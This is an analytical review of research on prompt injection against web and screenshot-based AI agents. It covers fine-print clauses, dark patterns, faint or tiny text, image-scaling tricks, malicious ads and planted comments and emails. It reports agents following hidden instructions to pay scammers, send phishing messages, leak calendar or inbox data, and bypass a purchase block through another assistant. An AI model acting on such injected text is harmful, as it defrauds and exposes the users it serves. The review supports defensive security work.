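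For deceptive defaults, the paper's table and text conflict. The table says 76.92 per cent of people left the membership switched on, while the text says 35.90 per cent. The mismatch for manipulative friction is small, at 69.23 against 66.67 per cent. The discrepancy for defaults matters because the researchers use the lower figure to argue that people are more wary of preselected options than agents are. If the higher figure is correct, people did about as badly as Operator and only somewhat better than the other five agents.

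The human fine-print result is also hard to compare with the agents'. The researchers attribute it to people clicking through policies without reading them. That accounts for the 38 acceptances and agrees with the older studies of licence agreements and sign-up pages, but it does not explain why 35 people then entered sensitive information. Someone who has not read a clause cannot follow it, so either the request also appeared somewhere more visible or many participants did read the clause. Either way, the human figure does not measure the same behaviour as the agents'.

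The study is also weak evidence for the claim, made in both versions, that human oversight would do little to prevent such attacks. Participants did the tasks themselves, with invented data and nothing at stake, rather than watching an agent do them. An agent leaving an airline's website for no apparent reason might be easier to notice than a clause in a policy. The study asked participants before and after each task how willing they would be to let an agent do it, and their answers hardly changed. The researchers suggest that many had not realised there was an attack.

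### Do agents give all text equal weight?

Chen and colleagues think fine print works because agents, unlike people, give all visible text equal weight. According to their poster, they had already noticed agents acting on inconspicuous, irrelevant text and designed fine-print injection to exploit this. The experiment applies the equal-weight idea but does not test it, because the researchers never put the same instruction in a prominent place.

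Three properties of the attack change together. The clause is inconspicuous, the policy gives a reason for the request, and the text arrives in a window that opens in the middle of the task. Let $r(s, j, c)$ be the attack success rate for an instruction with salience $s$ (low or high), justification $j$ (yes or no) and channel $c$ (policy window or form). Equal weight would mean that

$$r(\text{low}, j, c) = r(\text{high}, j, c)$$

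for every $j$ and $c$. The study measured $r(\text{low}, \text{yes}, \text{window})$, which was 55 per cent over the six agents. Its nearest comparison is the phishing link, which also sends the agent to another site to enter personal data. That is roughly $r(\text{high}, \text{no}, \text{form})$, and it was 19 per cent.

If an agent gives small print the same weight as prominent text, that can explain why small print is no obstacle to an attack, but not why an instruction there works better than one in plain view. The gap of 36 percentage points would then have to come from the justification, the window or some other difference between the two pages.

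A second explanation, from the researchers themselves, is that the policy's request seems more plausible. The extra box and the phishing link make abrupt requests unrelated to the task, while the policy presents its request as a normal part of the procedure. The results of the persuasion attack fit this explanation. It urged agents to turn on an optional membership, and they did so in only 2 of 234 runs, so they seldom take an extra step just because a page encourages it. They took the policy's extra step far more often, perhaps because it looked required to finish the task. But the policy also asks for a different action and appears at a different moment, so this comparison can't establish the cause either.

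In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested salience directly by varying the appearance of one item on shopping, travel and news pages without changing its content. They tested four agents, all working from screenshots, with 50 trials for each variant. OpenAI's agent clicked the unaltered item in 36.4 per cent of trials. An orange background raised this to 49.6 per cent, and moving the item to a sidebar lowered it to 5.5 per cent. Enlarging the item also generally attracted clicks. The drop for the sidebar resembles banner blindness in human visitors.

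This is evidence against the view that agents generally give equal weight to prominent and inconspicuous content, but it doesn't directly show how they treat instructions in fine print. Yu and colleagues tested agents choosing among harmless products, hotels and articles. Prominence might affect which hotel a model chooses without affecting whether it obeys an instruction.

The form in which the policy reached the agents may matter more. Chen and colleagues describe all six agents as working from screenshots without access to the page's structure. However, Guo and colleagues inspected Browser Use's source code and found that it gives the model the page's parsed HTML elements along with the screenshot. The code may have changed between the two studies, but Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 are text-only models and could not have used a screenshot. If the policy arrived as text, the model could not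 see that it was in fine print, and equal treatment would result from how the software encoded the page.

Operator, the only one of the six agents that depended on the screenshot, was the least affected by the fine print. It may have seen only the part of the policy that fitted in the window. But it also stopped most readily, so the smaller effect could be due to its input, its caution, or both.

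### Terms of service, footnotes and footers

The results so far concern one format, a privacy policy in a window. The closest test with terms of service is in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes several of the same researchers. They built imitation websites, each with a single manipulative feature. On one, the user wants to subscribe to a video creator, and a clause about sharing the user's data is deep in a scrollable box of terms. To avoid the trap, the agent or person has to find the clause and abandon the subscription.

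Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running on Browser Use, failed this test. Anthropic's Computer Use and Operator stopped to ask the user, which the researchers counted separately. Twenty-two people also each did half of the study's 16 tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator doing the other half, which they could stop at any point. Only 20 per cent of those working alone avoided the hidden clause, compared with 33.3 per cent of those watching the recording. With about eleven people in each condition, the difference is one or two people.

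The clause in this experiment states a harmful condition rather than an instruction, and the agent's mistake is to accept it. In the privacy-policy attack, the mistake is to act on a clause that people pass over. Agents that gave every sentence equal weight should at least have noticed the data-sharing clause. They may have read it and carried on because the user had asked for a subscription, or the text may never have reached the model. Tang and colleagues find the first pattern elsewhere in their study, where agents noticed a problem but left it alone because fixing it would take extra steps. In either case, buried text does not automatically control an agent. It seems to have more influence when it tells the agent to do something that looks like the next step.

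No known experiment places instructions in a footnote, page footer or short disclaimer, and results for a policy window may not carry over. The window appears just after the agent submits a form, when it expects a response, and the agent has to deal with it, whereas a footer is always present and requires no action. An agent working from screenshots may never scroll down to the footer, while a browser-use agent may receive it with every page if the software includes it in the text list. Footers could therefore be a weaker channel or a more persistent one, and the measured rates of 18 to 74 per cent cannot be assumed to apply to them.

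### A second comparison of people and agents

A dark pattern is an interface design that manipulates people into choices against their own interests, such as a deceptive default or a hidden clause. Guo and colleagues tested nine dark patterns on people and agents, in more realistic conditions than the earlier studies. They used a browser extension to insert 123 manipulative elements into live pages of 55 consumer websites, and wrote 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus, that would lead the user past them. In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 29 human participants believed the elements came from the websites.

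The agents were newer than those in the fine-print study. Three ran on Browser Use, one each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other two, OpenAI's and Anthropic's computer-use agents, saw only screenshots. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which each agent avoided the trap, or the lowest and highest rates where agents in a group differed.

| Pattern | What the page does | People | Browser Use, three models | Screenshot only, two agents |
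|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | Makes one option look like the main one | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2–100.0 |
| Fake social proof | Claims that many others chose it | 90.9 | 93.3–93.9 | 92.6–93.3 |
| Forced action | Makes an unwanted step look compulsory | 91.7 | 91.2–91.7 | 82.9–84.8 |
| Confirm shaming | Words the refusal to cause guilt | 85.3 | 87.5–93.9 | 82.9–97.1 |
| Pop-up ad | Interrupts with an offer | 86.2 | 93.1–100.0 | 65.5 |
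| Disguised ad | Makes an ad look like a page control | 60.0 | 45.2–69.0 | 83.9 |
| Trick wording | Uses confusing phrases | 46.7 | 42.9–52.3 | 34.1–44.1 |
| Preselection | Turns on an option in advance | 44.1 | 13.3–36.7 | 18.8–24.1 |
| Hidden information | Hides a cost or condition | 17.6 | 8.3–8.6 | 9.4–14.7 |

Overall, people avoided 67.5 per cent of the traps and the agents between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between people and agents, either overall or for any single pattern. This does not show that the two are equally susceptible. With only about 35 tasks per pattern, even the gap between 44.1 per cent for people and 13.3 per cent for Gemini on preselection was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human participants were also young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers.

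Both people and agents resisted open pressure but failed when something was concealed or already decided. The hidden-information score should be read with some caution, because an agent failed if it never clicked a line that would reveal an extra fee. Someone who did not care about the fee would also fail.

The results for the two advertising patterns also depended on the agent's input. Screenshot agents had more trouble with pop-up ads, where the researchers found that the close button was often hard to see. Browser Use finds the button in the page code and marks it with a box. The same boxes may make disguised ads harder to avoid. On a coffee chain's page, the software drew a box around the fake button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it, while the screenshot agents saw the button and the label together. The researchers based this explanation on a manual review of some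 runs and did not test it separately. Both patterns were ordinary advertisements without instructions for an agent, so the avoidance rates are weak evidence of how agents would handle adversarial pop-ups.

*DECEPTICON* (2025), a larger study of dark patterns, found that agents fell for the traps in more than 70 per cent of tasks, while its 200 human participants did so in 31.0 per cent on generated pages and 33.4 per cent on pages from the real web. The human rates almost match the 32.5 per cent in Guo and colleagues' study, so the two studies differ mainly in their results for agents. The choice of traps or of models could produce such a gap. The claim that agents fall for dark patterns about as often as people do should therefore be limited to the agents and designs in Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

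The studies agree more closely on defaults, at least for agents. The five Browser Use models in Chen and colleagues' study left the membership switched on in 87 to 100 per cent of runs, and the newer agents in Guo and colleagues' study failed to undo the preselected option in 63 to 87 per cent of encounters. People failed in 56 per cent of encounters in Guo and colleagues' study, and in 67 per cent of cases when working alone in Tang and colleagues' study. Both human figures lie between the two contradictory ones from the fine-print study, so they cannot show which of those is correct, but they make the higher one less surprising.

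A default can cause harm without any instruction, because the agent only has to leave it alone. When the VIP membership started on, it stayed on in 216 of 234 runs. Agents turned it on in only 2 of 234 runs when it started off, despite persuasion on the page. Apparently they mostly left the switch as they found it. Agents can notice an option and still leave it on. In Tang and colleagues' test of a preselected consent box, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted in their reasoning that the box was already ticked, but left it that way. One of the two reasoned that it therefore didn't need to interact with the box.

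## How small or faint can the text be and still work?

If an agent receives a privacy policy as a string of characters, the size and colour of the print make no difference. An agent that works from screenshots reads the policy from an image, where letters can be too small or pale to make out. An attacker who shrinks or fades text to hide it from the user therefore risks hiding it from the model too.

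### From pixels to words

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, and three numbers between 0 and 255 give each pixel's red, green and blue. Software often shrinks the image before passing it to the model, to save computing power or to meet a size limit. If the width goes from $W$ to $W'$ pixels, letters of height $h$ end up with the height

$$h' = h \cdot \frac{W'}{W}.$$

Shrinking a screenshot from 1,920 to 1,280 pixels across turns 12-pixel letters into 8-pixel ones. Each new pixel replaces more than one old pixel, so thin strokes blur into the background or vanish. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks that exploit this resizing and compares resizing to sampling a patterned ribbon as it moves past. Someone who samples too rarely misses parts of the pattern and may reconstruct a different one.

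The model's vision encoder then typically cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with the tokens of the user's request. At a comfortable reading size, a patch holds about two letters. With 8-pixel type it may hold half a dozen, and the encoder must represent them all in a list of the same length. The model usually recognises letters without a separate program, because it learned to do so from training images that contain them. Some products add optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters.

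A model can in principle use contrast too faint for a person to see. If letters with a grey value of 245 lie on a white background of 255, a person may see only blank space, but the difference is still in the image data. Colour can also help to hide text from people, because human eyes pick out fine detail mainly through differences in brightness. Pale blue letters on yellow may be almost as bright as their background even though their blue values are far apart.

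Models are not generally better than people at seeing faint things, however. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight small open models images of visual noise and asked whether they contained a pattern. For each fineness of pattern $f$, the researchers defined sensitivity as

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{C_{50}(f)},$$

where $C_{50}$ is the contrast at which the model answers yes half the time. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. Their answers also depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question, and detecting a pattern is much easier than reading. In a test of reading itself, *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), leading models read clean text almost perfectly but did far worse on altered Chinese idioms and English words that people could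 still read.

### Where reading breaks down

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested how small text in an image can be before models stop following it. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests in black on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at twelve type sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and told the models to follow the instructions in the image. Between 6 and 10 pixels, the share of requests the models complied with rose from 0.3 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-4o, from 1.2 to 21.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 15.0 to 73.5 per cent for Mistral Large 3, and from 23.9 to 43.1 per cent for the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. Larger type made little further difference, which puts the threshold for clean black type at about 8 to 10 pixels.

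Contrast mattered much less. With 20-pixel type, halving the contrast changed the rates by at most about three percentage points, while heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18.0 to 0.7 per cent. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two encoders to measure how closely each image matched the same words as plain text. Compliance was higher where the match was closer, as expected if the threshold depends on legibility.

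This experiment gave the models no other task, so it can't show whether text in an image would override a user's request. A low compliance rate also doesn't always mean that the model couldn't read the text. GPT-4o complied with 35.6 per cent of the requests as plain text, but with no more than 7.7 per cent as images at any text size. It could presumably read 28-pixel letters and refused anyway.

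Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, tested reading on its own by asking four small open models to read single words at different contrasts. Accuracy rose steeply within a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. One model can therefore read pale grey text that another cannot. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how well models answer questions given as plain text and as images of text, and very small fonts widened the gap for most models.

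### Three recent models with a competing task

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the fine-print researchers, ran the most informative tests in *Repeat-After-Me*. They took 100 scanned documents, each paired with a question a user might ask about it, and added a line of text to the image. The attack succeeded only if the model called a particular tool with exactly the details the attacker wanted. A tool is a function through which an agent acts, such as one that pays a bill or deletes a code repository. The developer's instructions allowed the call only if the user explicitly requested it, and the user had asked only about the document. For each image, another language model tried up to 1,600 wordings of the line.

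By default, the line ran across the top of the image on a black strip. The researchers then varied one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Rendering of the added line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| 8-pixel type | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| 10-pixel type | 9 | 13 | 76 |
| 12-pixel type | 12 | 34 | 71 |
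| 14-pixel type | 19 | 35 | 88 |
| 16-pixel type | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 20-pixel type | 32 | 42 | 65 |
| 24-pixel type | 32 | 39 | 70 |
| Strip at 102 (default is 0, black) | 40 | 40 | 77 |
| Strip at 128 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| Strip at 178 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| Strip at 200 | 0 | 7 | 82 |
| Strip at 238, nearly the page colour | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Centre of the image | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Left side | 1 | 14 | 36 |
| Right side | 7 | 6 | 45 |

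At 8 pixels, the attack rarely worked on Claude or GPT-5.5. Its success rate on GPT-5.5 rose quickly with larger type and was near its maximum at 16 pixels, while the rate on Claude rose slowly and was only 32 per cent at 24 pixels. The rate on Gemini varied between 65 and 88 per cent without a clear trend. With 100 images, each Gemini figure has a margin of error of up to nine points either way, which accounts for much of the variation.

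Low contrast had an even stronger effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, but again hardly any on Gemini. The attack on Claude had already stopped working at a strip value of 178. If the values are ordinary grey levels, a person could still easily see that strip on a white page. When the strip was close to the page colour, the attack failed on every image for both Claude and GPT-5.5. A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of 3 per cent, which could matter to an attacker who reaches many users.

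Position affected all three models, including Gemini. The line was most effective at the top, and GPT-5.5 never obeyed it in the centre. A line at the side may have to wrap into a narrow column, so its shape may have changed along with its position.

These results are for single images with a tool call as the goal, not success rates for web pages. The models did not have to scroll, choose between buttons or carry out a task over many steps. The images were also part of the user's message. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's words. They do not say whether they searched for new wording for each rendering. If they kept wording that suited the default rendering, an attacker who tuned the wording for small or faint text might succeed more often than the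 table shows.

Two other tests used the default rendering. In the first, the attack tried to extract a private detail from the developer's instructions, and it worked on 90 per cent of images for Claude and 99 per cent for the other two models. In the second, the researchers simulated OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to chat channels, and tried to make it overwrite one of its own instruction files. A text message alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 per cent of cases against Gemini. Adding an image raised the rates to 90 and 100 per cent respectively. The researchers then sent one such image and message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

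### Do models weigh all text equally?

The fine-print study suggested that agents give a disclaimer about the same weight as a headline. In the notation used for that study, the success rate $r(s, j, c)$ would then stay the same when only the salience $s$ changes. *Repeat-After-Me* comes close to testing this by varying text size and contrast. When the type changed from the default size to 8 pixels, the success rate fell by 40 percentage points for Claude, 42 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for Gemini, though the 9-point drop could be due to chance.

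The claim is therefore wrong for two of the three models. For Gemini, it is roughly right about size and contrast, although Gemini's rate also fell by half or more when the line moved to the left side. These results don't contradict the claim for agents that receive a page as text, as most of those in the fine-print study probably did.

Perhaps Claude and GPT-5.5 could not read the small and faint lines, while Gemini could. Chen, Tsai and colleagues do not report testing this directly by asking each model to copy out the line in every rendering. When they blurred the default images by halving their resolution and enlarging them again, the attack's success rate fell from 47 to 4 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 47 to 25 per cent for Claude, and from 85 to 57 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.5 seems to have particular trouble with degraded text, which is indirect evidence that it could not read the small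 and faint lines.

Another possible reason is that the attacks on Gemini succeeded by a wider margin, though this doesn't fit the GPT-5.5 results very well. The search for wording ended at the first success, which took a median of one round for Gemini, 12 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Claude. Wording that only just works may fail after any change to the image. But when the researchers put successful wording on a different document with a different question, the attack kept 64 per cent of its success against GPT-5.5 and 66 per cent against Gemini. The GPT-5.5 wording withstood that change about as well as the Gemini wording, yet it failed once the text was small or blurred.

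Claude's results are harder to explain by legibility alone. Its rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent between 12 and 24 pixels, although Balakrishnan and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model did no better with type larger than 10 pixels. Part of the difference could arise because large scans are shrunk before they reach the model. Claude may also read inconspicuous text but give it less weight. The effect of position suggests that all three models do this, since text at the side of an image should be about as legible as text of the same size at the top.

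Experiments on smaller models show directly that the appearance of legible words can change their influence. Ide and colleagues showed models short texts that mixed praise and criticism, and scored each verdict as 1 for positive, 0 for neutral or −1 for negative. Colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. Colour barely changed the verdicts of two other models, both from the LLaVA family. It also had no effect on Qwen2-VL in longer texts with the praise in one half and the criticism in the other, where the model's verdict always matched the second half.

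In another test, the researchers printed one misleading word in black and faded the text around it. As the surrounding text became paler, the share of answers containing the misleading word rose from 24 to 36 per cent for IDEFICS2-8B, which read poorly throughout, but only from 4 to 6 per cent for Qwen2-VL, by far the best reader of the four. Prominence may matter most when a model cannot read the rest of the page well. This could also be why size and contrast did not affect Gemini, which may read small and pale text better, but nobody has tested this on the larger models.

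### Faint text in photographs and screenshots

In an older experiment, attacks succeeded less often as the text blended into the picture. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) put instructions into ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4 Turbo without a user request. The attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the photograph. The most effective wordings worked every time in large, bright purple letters. When the researchers shrank the purple letters, the average success rate over eight wordings fell from 38 per cent at the largest of five small sizes to 10 per cent at two-thirds of that size and zero at one-third.

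They then based the colour of the letters on the average colour of the surface behind them. The attack worked 64 per cent of the time when the letters were 20 brightness steps lighter than that average, 52 per cent at 15 steps and 18 per cent with no difference. It probably still worked sometimes with no difference because a real wall or pavement varies in colour, so parts of the letters stand out. Blending the letters into the photograph pixel by pixel hid them better, but the attack then never worked more than 10 per cent of the time. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the blended text as nearly invisible but report no test with human viewers. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and it was given no competing task.

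Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* demonstrated the problem in a working product, Perplexity's Comet browser, in October 2025. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers put instructions on a page in faint light blue text on a yellow background, which a user would have difficulty seeing. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant read the instructions and followed them using its browser tools.

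Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, showed that the attack was possible in Comet at the time. They give no success rate, so their demonstration doesn't show how reliable it was. They suspected that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it, because the browser's code is not public. If it did, the language model received the faint letters as ordinary characters, with no sign that they had been faint. Ignoring pale text in images would then not protect the model.

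### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Shrinking an image usually makes small text unreadable, but an attacker can also use it to reveal hidden text. A resizing program calculates each new pixel from several old ones, often giving some more weight than others. Someone who knows the method can make a picture that looks harmless to the user at full size but shows an instruction in the smaller copy the model receives.

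Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI service Genspark. In Gemini's command-line tool, a picture caused the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. This didn't require the user's approval because the researchers had connected the tool to an outside service in a default configuration that approved every action automatically. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model receives.

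The attacker has to work out which resizing method a system uses, since an image made for one may fail on another. Repeated attempts can partly make up for this. In a small study, *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted their images according to the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported an average success rate of 84.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed images. Both demonstrations used images sent to the system as files. A web page probably gives an attacker less control, because the browser may first resize the image to fit the page and the agent's software may then shrink the whole screenshot.

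Making text readable at one size but not another doesn't always require such exact knowledge of the software. Shrinking an image removes thin outlines but preserves broad areas of light and dark. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) uses images with one text drawn in outlines and another in shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten human readers read both texts in 96.0 per cent of the images, while the models read only one. At 64 by 64 pixels, the readers read 98.7 per cent of the shaded texts but none of the outlined ones.

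In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) turned this effect into an attack. They generated 300 pictures of textured scenes such as foliage and woven cloth, each with an instruction worked into the texture, and asked four commercial models to describe them. An attack succeeded if the model did not report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the picture was reduced to 64 by 64. This happened in 58.75 per cent of cases on average, compared with 17.68 per cent for reductions to 128 by 128 and 5.60 per cent for reductions to 336 by 336.

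Zhao and colleagues present a width of 64 pixels as a stress test, and few agents could use a screen reduced to that size. They do not claim that people cannot see the text at full size, since their criterion depends only on what the models report. Being able to read an instruction is not enough to make an agent follow it. On web pages containing these pictures, Gemini 3 Flash reported a hidden instruction in 67.67 per cent of cases, but took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00 per cent, compared with 2.33 per cent at baseline. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 30.33, 3.67 and 1.67 per cent. If each rate covers all 300 pictures, the attack added five harmful actions for Gemini and six for GPT-4o.

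### The attacker's trade-off

Nagaraja and colleagues describe a tradeoff between hiding text from people and getting the model to follow it reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fit this well, since the attack lost most of its effect on both when the text was small or pale. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because the attack worked almost as well on it when the text was nearly invisible. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can't rely on nearly invisible text to work.

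Hiding the message in pixel changes with no readable text has worked even less well. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried an existing method that alters an image too subtly for people to notice. It produced the required tool call from Gemini on 10 per cent of images, and never from Claude or GPT-5.5.

Fine print and pop-ups largely avoid the trade-off because they rely on people's inattention rather than the limits of their eyesight. Making the text fainter would gain the attacker little, and would make the attack less effective against two of these three models.

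## How does such content reach the pages agents visit, and has it been used?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the malicious content straight into the page or the screenshot. A real attacker first has to get it in front of someone else's agent. Suppose that $N$ agent runs might come across the content, that the agent sees it in a share $v$ of them, and that it obeys in a share $r$ of the runs in which it sees it. The attacker can then expect

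$$N \cdot v \cdot r$$

successes. Experiments usually keep $v$ close to 1 and measure $r$. The delivery route largely determines $N$ and $v$, and it also limits the form that the content can take.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Pop-up | Fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own website | A domain and a way to attract agents | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else's website | A way to break in | Yes | Yes |
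| Advertising slot | Money and an ad that passes review | Within the ad formats on offer | A few lines, or more on the linked page |
| Review, comment or email | An account or an address | Rarely | Yes |
| Phone notification | A way to trigger one on the user's phone | A brief banner | No, too little room |
| Altered phone app | A user who installs it | Yes, inside that app | Yes, inside that app |

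### The attacker's own website

An attacker who owns a site can put anything on it but still has to get agents to visit it. One way is search poisoning, which means filling a page with keywords so that it ranks high for a query an agent is likely to make.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security firm's report from July 2026, documents two campaigns that worked this way. In one, the attackers published fake documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for coding agents to find. They used text far outside the visible area to tell the agent that it could fix an error only by buying a three-dollar developer licence. They repeated the offer in JSON-LD, a metadata format that helps search engines interpret a page. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key. The site also displayed the payment options visibly, so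 it was a trap for human developers as well. Ten GitHub code repositories, all from one account, linked to this site and nine similar ones.

In the other campaign, the attackers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar-looking web address. Near the bottom of the page, they hid instructions for language models to treat the site as the official DeBank and rank it first. The attackers wanted the agent to recommend the fake site, so the attack could work without the agent clicking or paying for anything.

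Zscaler then built its own agent with a browsing tool and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it on the fake library site with 26 models. No real money was at risk. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other websites but not the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had nothing else. Zscaler does not say how often it ran each model, so four out of 26 is the share of models that paid, not an attack success rate.

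These results come from a sandbox, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than those requested in the scam, which Zscaler suspects came from earlier attacks. Zscaler documents no loss by any agent's user, although the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns.

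An attacker who breaks into an existing site, like the intruder in the airline example, gets its visitors and reputation along with full control of the page. Breaking in requires a security flaw or a stolen password, and *AdInject* criticises earlier experiments for assuming that attackers can rewrite a site's code. The criticism is partly fair for a large, well-maintained site, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who owns the site.

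### An advertising slot

An advertiser can place content on other people's websites without hacking them. *AdInject* tested an attacker who could supply only static content. It copied the display formats of AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on websites, and used the same ad for every task. The ad told the agent that it was blocking content needed for the task, and the button that appeared to close the ad was actually its link.

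They tested it on 72 VisualWebArena tasks and 43 OSWorld tasks involving a browser, and counted the attack as successful if the agent clicked the ad. The table shows the percentage of VisualWebArena tasks in which this happened.

| Model | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 94 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 67 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 67 | 40 |

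All three models clicked more often when they received a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree. On OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, clicked the ad in only 22 to 24 per cent of tasks. The researchers suspect that it is less easily diverted from the task than the other models are.

Clicking the ad seldom prevented the agent from finishing its task. With the tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o completed 46 per cent of tasks with the ad on the page and 45 per cent without it, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the click. But the experiment did not include an attacker's page after the click, and such a page could make it much harder for the agent to return to its task.

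The wording strongly affected how often agents clicked. In the same set-up, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement or an ad that told them to disregard their instructions. GPT-4o clicked a fake virus alert in 21 per cent of tasks and Claude in 1 per cent, while an ad based on a guess at the user's request drew clicks in 4 and 3 per cent. The researchers wrote these alternatives themselves, so they may be weaker than the originals, but the pattern resembles the fine-print results, where agents also tended to follow an instruction that looked like a necessary step.

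A refined version used GPT-4o to guess from the website's homepage what visitors might want, and worked several guesses into the ad. This raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 38 to 64 per cent with the tree alone and from 67 to 77 per cent with a screenshot. The attacker must know which site will carry the ad.

Size mattered more than it had for Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups. Reducing the ad from 8 to 4 per cent of the screen lowered the rate from 94 to 38 per cent for a Set-of-Mark agent, but enlarging it to 12 per cent had almost no effect. The ad carried more text than the earlier pop-ups, which may have made it harder to read when small. A banner worked in 77 per cent of tasks and a sidebar ad in 81 per cent, although websites without a sidebar showed the pop-up version instead.

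General warnings about distracting content or advertisements left GPT-4o's rate above 92 per cent. A warning that named the ad's button lowered the rate to 57 per cent when the researchers added the warning to the user's task, and to 89 per cent when they put it in the system prompt, but a defender would rarely know the button's label in advance.

The study's weak point is how it delivered the ad. The researchers' own program inserted it into every page the test browser opened, so no advertising network reviewed the ad or decided where to show it. The researchers argue that commercial interests make ad review fairly lenient, but they did not submit an ad to a real network.

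In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI systems that check advertisements. One page contained 24 attempts, using different methods of concealment. The firm knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-checking system.

An ad might also do harm without being clicked. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, even when one is embedded in the other, but an agent can read both. University of Washington researchers exploited this in Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, to make a website steal information from another site embedded in it. They compared the attack to an ad on an email site taking information from the user's emails, although in that case the embedded ad would be stealing from the page around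 it.

### Comments, reviews and emails

Attackers can often post on someone else's site for free, but the site controls the layout, so they can usually add text, a picture or a link but cannot draw a pop-up over the page. In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave showed that a hidden prompt in a public Reddit post could make Perplexity's Comet browser carry out malicious instructions, according to Futurism's *Agent Grift*.

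Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a longer attack that the security firm presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Zenity chose Atlas because the firm considered it the hardest target available. A researcher acting as the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a thread on X. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a comment planted in the thread led the agent to a page with the actual instructions, so the comment only had to get the agent to a site the attacker fully controlled.

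The agent then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and sent a phishing message to every contact. The attackers had tied their instructions to the user's request, a method Zenity calls intent collision. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, they also told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users, and exploited safety filters designed for English.

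In another demonstration, the agent filled a cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's protections stopped it from completing the purchase, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so without any injected prompt.

Attackers can use email in a similar way. Zenity also attacked Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome with an email containing invisible instructions, which took effect when the user asked for a summary of recent messages. SecurityWeek reports that the attack could copy the user's inbox to the attacker's server.

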